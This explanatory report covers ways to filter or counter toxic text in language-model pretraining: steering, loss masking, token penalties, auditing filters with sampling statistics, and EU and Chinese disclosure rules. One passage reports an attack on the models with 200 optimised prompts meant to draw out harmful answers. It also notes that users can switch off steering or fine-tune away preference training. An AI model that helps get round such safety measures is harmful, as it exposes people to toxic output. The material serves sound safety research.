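The best time to introduce such material depends on how people will use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data but trained some models only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of training. Before any further training, these models were the safest when generating text normally, and a model trained only on safe pages throughout was the least safe. With the marker-based search, including the marked text from the start worked best. Models that received this material earlier also saw more refusals and rewritten pages, so timing was not the only difference. However, seeing more of this material did not consistently make a model safer.

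### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to a clean corpus. They suspected that a model that had learned to represent toxicity well would be easier to make polite afterwards.

Researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, alone or with enough 4chan text added to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data. The amount of clean C4 text was the same for every model. They trained each version twice with different random starting points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 school and university subjects, hardly changed.

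Next, they tried several ways of making each model less toxic. For prompting, they added an instruction to be respectful. For steering, they shifted the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, away from a direction associated with toxicity. They also fine-tuned models on example answers and, separately, used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and *RealToxicityPrompts*, and used loss on ordinary web text to measure how much each method damaged the model's general ability.

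| | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*: clean | *RealToxicityPrompts*: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
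| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model before treatment. It was less toxic after every treatment, though only slightly after fine-tuning on examples. The preference training row is the most relevant to today's chat assistants, because developers commonly use such methods. In that row, adding 4chan text reduced toxicity a good deal and barely raised the loss.

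Adding 4chan text made steered models less toxic only until it reached 10% of the data. Above that share, their toxicity rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, the ToxiGen score was 33.9 at 5% 4chan text, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to find the right share by experiment. They included 25% only to make sure they had gone past the best share.

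### A more separable representation

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's activations. A model has to store more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions, each scaled to length 1, the entanglement of concept i is its largest overlap with any other concept:

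entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Suppose a model's direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with its direction for medical language. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from medical language, which could damage answers about medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, they would move only 0.2 units. The theory is that a concept that is rare in training has to share its direction with more common ones, and that more examples give it a direction of its own.

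The researchers first tested this on tiny models with four internal dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. As they added examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement fell towards that of the other patterns. In the Olmo models, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to each detect toxic text from one small part of the model's activations. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The gain is small, but more of the parts reached high accuracy, which matters because steering changes only the 30 best. The comparison leaves out the model with 10% 4chan text, which gave the best results with steering.

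Sam and colleagues found something similar with marks. The earlier they introduced the special marker, the more easily a probe could separate safe pages from unsafe ones. But the models with the clearest separation were the safest only with the marker-based search, which uses that separation directly. A clearer internal representation seems to help when a developer has a method that uses it.

The loss figures only partly fit the theory. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should do less collateral damage to it. Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03, but strong steering raised it by 0.28 for the clean model and by 0.61 for the 4chan model, from 2.62 to 3.23. At that higher loss, the 4chan model typically gives the right next token a probability of 4.0%, down from 7.3%. A fairer comparison uses settings that do similar damage. With medium steering, the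 4chan model had about the same loss as the strongly steered clean model and a much lower ToxiGen score (8.2 compared with 19.8). Their *RealToxicityPrompts* scores were almost equal, at 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one.

### How far to trust the result

These models are small and were trained on about 20 billion tokens, while developers now use trillions. 4chan is also full of open abuse and C4 is already partly cleaned, whereas most web corpora fall somewhere in between. Mendu and colleagues estimated that about 4% of raw Common Crawl pages are toxic by their broad definition, so an unfiltered corpus may already contain enough toxic examples. The 4chan study is therefore better evidence for filtering less than for adding 4chan data.

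The study measured toxicity only with Perspective, which missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. A model that had switched from insults to polite contempt would therefore score as much less toxic than it was. The probes were also trained on ToxiGen, which may be why steering worked better on ToxiGen prompts than on the others.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 automatically optimised prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without steering, they succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

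Anyone who downloads the model can switch off steering, just as they can switch off an output filter, and would then have the more toxic of the two models. Preference training is harder to remove because it changes the weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken it.

### Excluding only the harmful words

Loss masking lets a developer keep a toxic word in the text without training the model to write it, by leaving chosen tokens out of the loss. In "He called her a [slur] and lost his job", the model is not trained to predict the slur, but it is still trained to predict "lost his job" with the slur in its context, so it can learn what tends to follow such a word. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, found that this improved models' ability to recognise toxic text without making their responses more toxic.

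*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares loss masking with removal, which also replaces the chosen tokens with a placeholder. The researchers wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents did.

This approach needs a label for every token. The researchers got theirs by looking for medical concepts in the activations of an existing model, then trained a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. This classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text. One trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse, which would help a builder who has page-level toxicity labels. Toxicity is probably harder to label this way, because a hostile argument can use only harmless words.

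After filtering, the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Although it lacked medical knowledge, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Loss masking gave slightly fewer refusals than no filtering, and the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

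This seems to conflict with the evidence that models need toxic text to learn to handle it. The researchers argue that the two tasks differ. A model trained without medical words only has to detect that a question contains words it has hardly seen. But a model trained without toxic pages has still seen nearly all the words in them, because "animals" and "disgusting" also appear in harmless text, so it has to recognise a use of those words that it never learned. In support, they found that the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not test toxicity. If it is right, the success of filtering medicine is weak evidence that filtering abuse would work.

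### Penalising the most influential tokens

*IF-GUIDE* describes a method that actively discourages the model from generating toxic words, which loss masking does not do. The method chooses tokens by their estimated effect on the model instead of by how offensive they look.

The method uses influence functions, which estimate how training on one piece of text changes a model's behaviour. The researchers took toxic and harmless continuations from *RealToxicityPrompts* and calculated which change in the model's weights would make the toxic ones more likely relative to the harmless ones. They then checked whether training on each token moves the weights in that direction. Suppose a model has two weights and the toxic direction is (2, −1). If training on a token moves the weights by (0.3, 0.1), the token scores 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it promotes toxicity. A token that produces a change of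 (0.1, 0.4) scores −0.2. The real calculation also corrects for how sensitive the loss is to each change.

The researchers selected high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus, starting with documents that contained many of them. They then trained a model with this loss, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token:

loss = −(sum of ln p over ordinary tokens) + (sum of ln p over selected tokens)

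The second sum reverses the usual incentive. If the model lowers a selected token's probability from 10% to 1%, that token's contribution falls from −2.30 to −4.61, which counts as an improvement.

The table compares methods on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Toxicity is the highest Detoxify score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. In the two filtered versions, clean text replaced the text the filter removed.

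| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity on web text | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 0.458 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter, threshold of 0.25 | 0.375 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| Preference training | 0.437 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| Second model steering each word choice | 0.162 | Not reported | 52.2% |
| Penalising influential tokens | 0.118 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

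The classifier filter reduced toxicity more than the word list did, and the penalty reduced it far more than either, but the penalty did the most damage to the model's general ability. The comparison relies heavily on Detoxify, which labelled the examples that guided the penalty, ran the filter and scored the results. When the researchers scored the results with a different classifier, trained to detect implied hostility, the penalty still reduced toxicity the most, but by a smaller margin. Toxicity was 0.245 with the penalty, 0.404 with the Detoxify filter and 0.548 with no treatment.

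Deleting influential text worked badly. With a smaller model and a simpler version of the influence score, the researchers had to remove half of the training examples to cut toxicity by a third, and perplexity rose by 21%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing individual tokens and penalising them.

All of these models trained on only a billion tokens, repeated four times. The method would take a lot of compute on a full corpus, since scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one H100 even with a 160-million-parameter model. At that speed, scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take about 112,000 H100 hours, about 19 times as long as Penedo and colleagues' educational classifier needed.

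Applying the penalty after pretraining may be enough. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models this way on up to 800 million tokens, toxicity fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. A developer could keep toxic text during pretraining and suppress it afterwards, but the researchers did not measure whether the resulting model could still recognise abuse.

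## Checking a filter and reporting what it did

Reading a sample of the pages that a filter removed shows how many of them were harmless. Finding out how many toxic pages it missed also requires reading pages that it kept, a step that is easy to skip. After filtering out information about weapons, Chen and colleagues reviewed flagged documents by hand and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, but they report no similar review of the documents they kept.

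### Drawing the sample

An efficient way to audit a filter is stratified sampling, which divides the documents into those that the filter flagged, borderline ones that scored just below the threshold, and the rest, and draws a separate random sample from each. A random sample of the whole corpus would also work, but reviewers would spend most of their time reading harmless pages. If 3% of the pages are toxic, 1,000 random pages contain only about 30 toxic ones. The builder has to keep the removed documents, or at least a record of them, until the audit is finished.

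People then judge each page by the filter's written definition of toxicity. They should read the whole page but not see its score, which could influence them. Several people should judge each page because people often disagree about toxicity.

### A worked example

Suppose a filter flags 5% of a corpus of 10 million documents, and the builder has people judge 2,000 pages.

| | Flagged | Borderline | Rest | Total |
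|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Documents judged | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Judged toxic | 200 (40%) | 25 (5%) | 10 (1%) | 235 |
| Estimated toxic documents in the corpus | 200,000 | 50,000 | 85,000 | 335,000 |

The last row weights the results to the full corpus by multiplying each share by the number of documents it represents. Precision is 40%, and recall is 200,000 ÷ 335,000, or 60%. Without the weighting, recall would appear to be 200 ÷ 235, or 85%. Checking only flagged and borderline documents would give 80%. Only 1% of the documents in the "rest" column are toxic, but the column is so large that it contains more of the missed toxic text than the borderline column does.

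For a share p measured on n pages, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives 4.3 percentage points for precision, so the true figure is probably between 36% and 44%. For the 1% in the "rest" column, the margin is only 0.6 points, but 0.6% of 8.5 million is over 50,000 documents. The margin for recall has to combine the uncertainty from all three samples. Let F be the estimated number of toxic documents that the filter flagged, M the number it missed, and s the standard error of each (the margin divided by 1.96). Then the margin for recall is about

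1.96 × √((M × s of F)² + (F × s of M)²) ÷ (F + M)²

With F = 200,000, M = 135,000 and standard errors of about 11,000 and 28,500, the margin is 10 points, so recall is between about 50% and 70%.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the "rest" column, so further judging should start there. Judging another 3,000 pages from it would reduce the margin for recall to about 6 points, while judging another 3,000 flagged pages would barely change it. A second classifier can reduce the number of pages that need judging. If it flags 200,000 of the 8.5 million remaining documents, and these contain 60,000 of the 85,000 missed toxic ones, judging 500 of them and 1,000 of the others would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

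When toxic pages are this rare, a sample can miss them entirely. If the judges find none in 1,000 pages, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of pages checked), or 25,500 documents in this corpus. The judges' mistakes also matter more. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless pages toxic, all ten toxic pages they found could be mistakes, so other people should recheck them.

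### Languages, sources and groups

An audit of the whole corpus gives only rough estimates for its smaller parts. A language with 2% of the documents would contribute only about ten flagged pages to the sample above, so the margin of error for the filter's precision in that language would be about 30 points. For a margin of 10 points, the builder needs about 90 flagged pages in each language. The same applies to sources, such as news sites or forums.

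To compare how a filter treats different groups of people, the most useful figure is usually the share of harmless documents mentioning each group that it flags. Suppose 20,000 documents mention gay people and the filter flags 4,000 of them. If 40% of the flagged documents and 2% of the others are toxic, the filter has flagged 2,400 of 18,080 harmless documents, or 13%. Across the whole corpus, it has flagged 300,000 of 9,665,000 harmless documents, or 3%. Precision is 40% in both cases, so a builder who compared only precision would not notice that the filter is about four times as likely to flag a harmless document that mentions gay people as a harmless document in the corpus overall.

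### Circular evaluation

Developers also check a filter by training a model on the filtered text and measuring how toxic its output is. If they use the same tool to filter the text and score the output, the results won't show the tool's errors. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. They found that researchers had used Perspective for both steps, and also to label training examples for other classifiers.

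In the invented figures below, the tool catches open abuse but misses politely worded hostility and flags some harmless text about gay people.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Model trained on unfiltered text | Model trained on filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 60 | 20 |
| Polite hostility, which the tool misses | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless text about gay people that the tool flags | 30 | 10 |
| Toxic according to the tool | 90 | 30 |
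| Actually toxic | 100 | 60 |

The tool measures a two-thirds drop in toxicity, but the real drop is 40%. The model also writes harmless text about gay people less often, and the tool scores this loss as an improvement.

Human judges are the best way to avoid circular evaluation, provided they read a random sample of the output and not only what the tool flagged.

A separately built classifier helps check a filter only if it was trained on different labels. Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective because it was trained on Jigsaw's labels. Celadon and the Apertus filters are also poor checks on each other, since both were trained on Llama 3.1's labels and may make the same mistakes.

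The builder can also run a second filter on the same corpus and have people judge the pages where the two disagree. This quickly exposes errors that only one filter makes, but finding pages that both miss requires a random sample of the pages where they agree. With enough computing time, the builder can train a small model on each filtered corpus and score both models with both filters. If each filter gives a better score to the model trained on its own selection, the scores probably reflect the filters' quirks more than the models' behaviour.

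### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the filtering, or at least to work out what it probably removed. Hartmann and colleagues advise recording the tool's version, the date of scoring and the threshold, and publishing the settings and instructions for any language model used as a judge. The date matters for any hosted service because a company can retrain its model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. The table gives a fuller record for the filter in the worked example, with invented details.

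| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Classifier version 2.1, with a link to the exact file; pages scored on 3–9 November 2026 |
| Definition | Insults, threats and hatred, except where the writer quotes them to report or condemn them; full instructions and source of the labels attached |
| Unit scored | Chunks of 500 tokens; each page gets its highest chunk score |
| Threshold and action | 0.8; pages above it deleted |
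| Text not filtered | Code, mathematics, and all languages except English and Polish |
| Share removed | 5% of documents and 8% of tokens, with separate figures for each language and type of source |
| Measured errors | Precision 40% (±4 points), recall 60% (±10 points); 3% of all harmless pages flagged, but 13% of those that mention gay people |
| Known weaknesses | Often flags court reports; misses coded insults |

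The share of documents removed from each subset of the data is as important as the total share removed. A filter that removes 5% of all documents might remove 4% of the English ones and 30% of the Polish ones, which would suggest a fault in the Polish classifier.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In one box, developers give a "general description of measures taken" to remove illegal content. The Commission lists blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples, and developers need not reveal trade secrets or details of their internal practices.

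The template therefore doesn't require developers to use a classifier or to name the one they used. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" only when the data probably include illegal material, particularly child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. Most insults, swearing and pornography are legal, so a developer can complete the box without mentioning a toxicity filter. Developers can add further information about how they processed the data in an optional box.

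Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

### What developers disclose

The largest developers say very little about harmful text in these summaries. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither company names a tool, defines harm, or reports a threshold or the share of text removed.

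Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers a whole family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In it, Google writes that its processing "may involve" filtering out pornographic or violent content. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google writes that the process does involve such filtering, but only "on a case-by-case basis", and doesn't specify the cases.

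Wording such as "may include" leaves unclear whether a company applied a given measure to a given model. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, criticised such wording in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), citing Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain methods. The lab also found that xAI named no measures in the illegal-content section of its summary for Grok.

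The lab grades the summaries using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By 12 January 2026, they had found only five summaries, none from a major developer. By December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary, though it could find none.

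| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

These grades cover the whole summary, including data sources and crawlers. Only 17 of the method's 242 criteria concern data processing, which includes respecting copyright as well as removing illegal content. So a developer could get a good grade while giving almost no information about a toxicity filter.

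Companies sometimes publish more in research posts than in official documents. For example, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report that their weapons filter, at a threshold of 0.939, lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would score 25%). However, they describe an experiment and do not link the filter to any released Claude model.

Open-model projects show that much fuller disclosure is possible. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the Apertus toxicity classifiers and the code that prepares the training data, along with charts of the scores in each of the nine languages. They also name the labelled examples they used and the datasets they left unfiltered. Anyone with enough computing time could rerun the filter and audit it as described above. The main gap is that the team gives no precision or recall for web pages.

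Such openness is unusual, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their survey of 55 reports that newer ones tend to be vaguer about filtering.

### What China's standard requires

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration set numerical limits in GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers whole AI services, including their training data. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it is also meant to support the official registration of services that could influence public opinion. A companion standard deals specifically with training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a 2024 draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but had not seen a public copy of the full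 final text.

Under GB/T 45654-2025, a developer must check a random sample from each source before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. This category covers 29 kinds of risk, including obscenity, ethnic hatred and discrimination, but also subversion of state power, harm to the national image and copyright infringement. It overlaps with toxicity but doesn't list ordinary rudeness.

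The result of the 5% rule depends on what the developer treats as one source, which under the standard can be a website, a data supplier or an entire public dataset. A forum full of abuse might fail as a website but pass as a tiny part of a large dataset. The rule also sets no sample size. If 5 of 100 sampled pages are harmful, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%.

The developer must also filter all training data before using it, and may use keywords, classifiers or manual spot checks. An appendix of reference methods describes classifiers as generally used for this filtering, and recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

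The same appendix sets out two tests of the filtered data. In the first, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. In the second, software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. A developer who used the same classifier to filter the data and run the second test would pass almost automatically, because the classifier would already have removed nearly everything it could recognise. The manual test avoids this problem but is lenient. Only 3.35% of the documents in the worked example are toxic, so if its definition of toxicity matched the appendix's list of risks, that corpus would probably pass the manual test before any filtering.

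Neither test counts the harmless text that the filter removed. A developer could delete every news report about a riot and still pass both.
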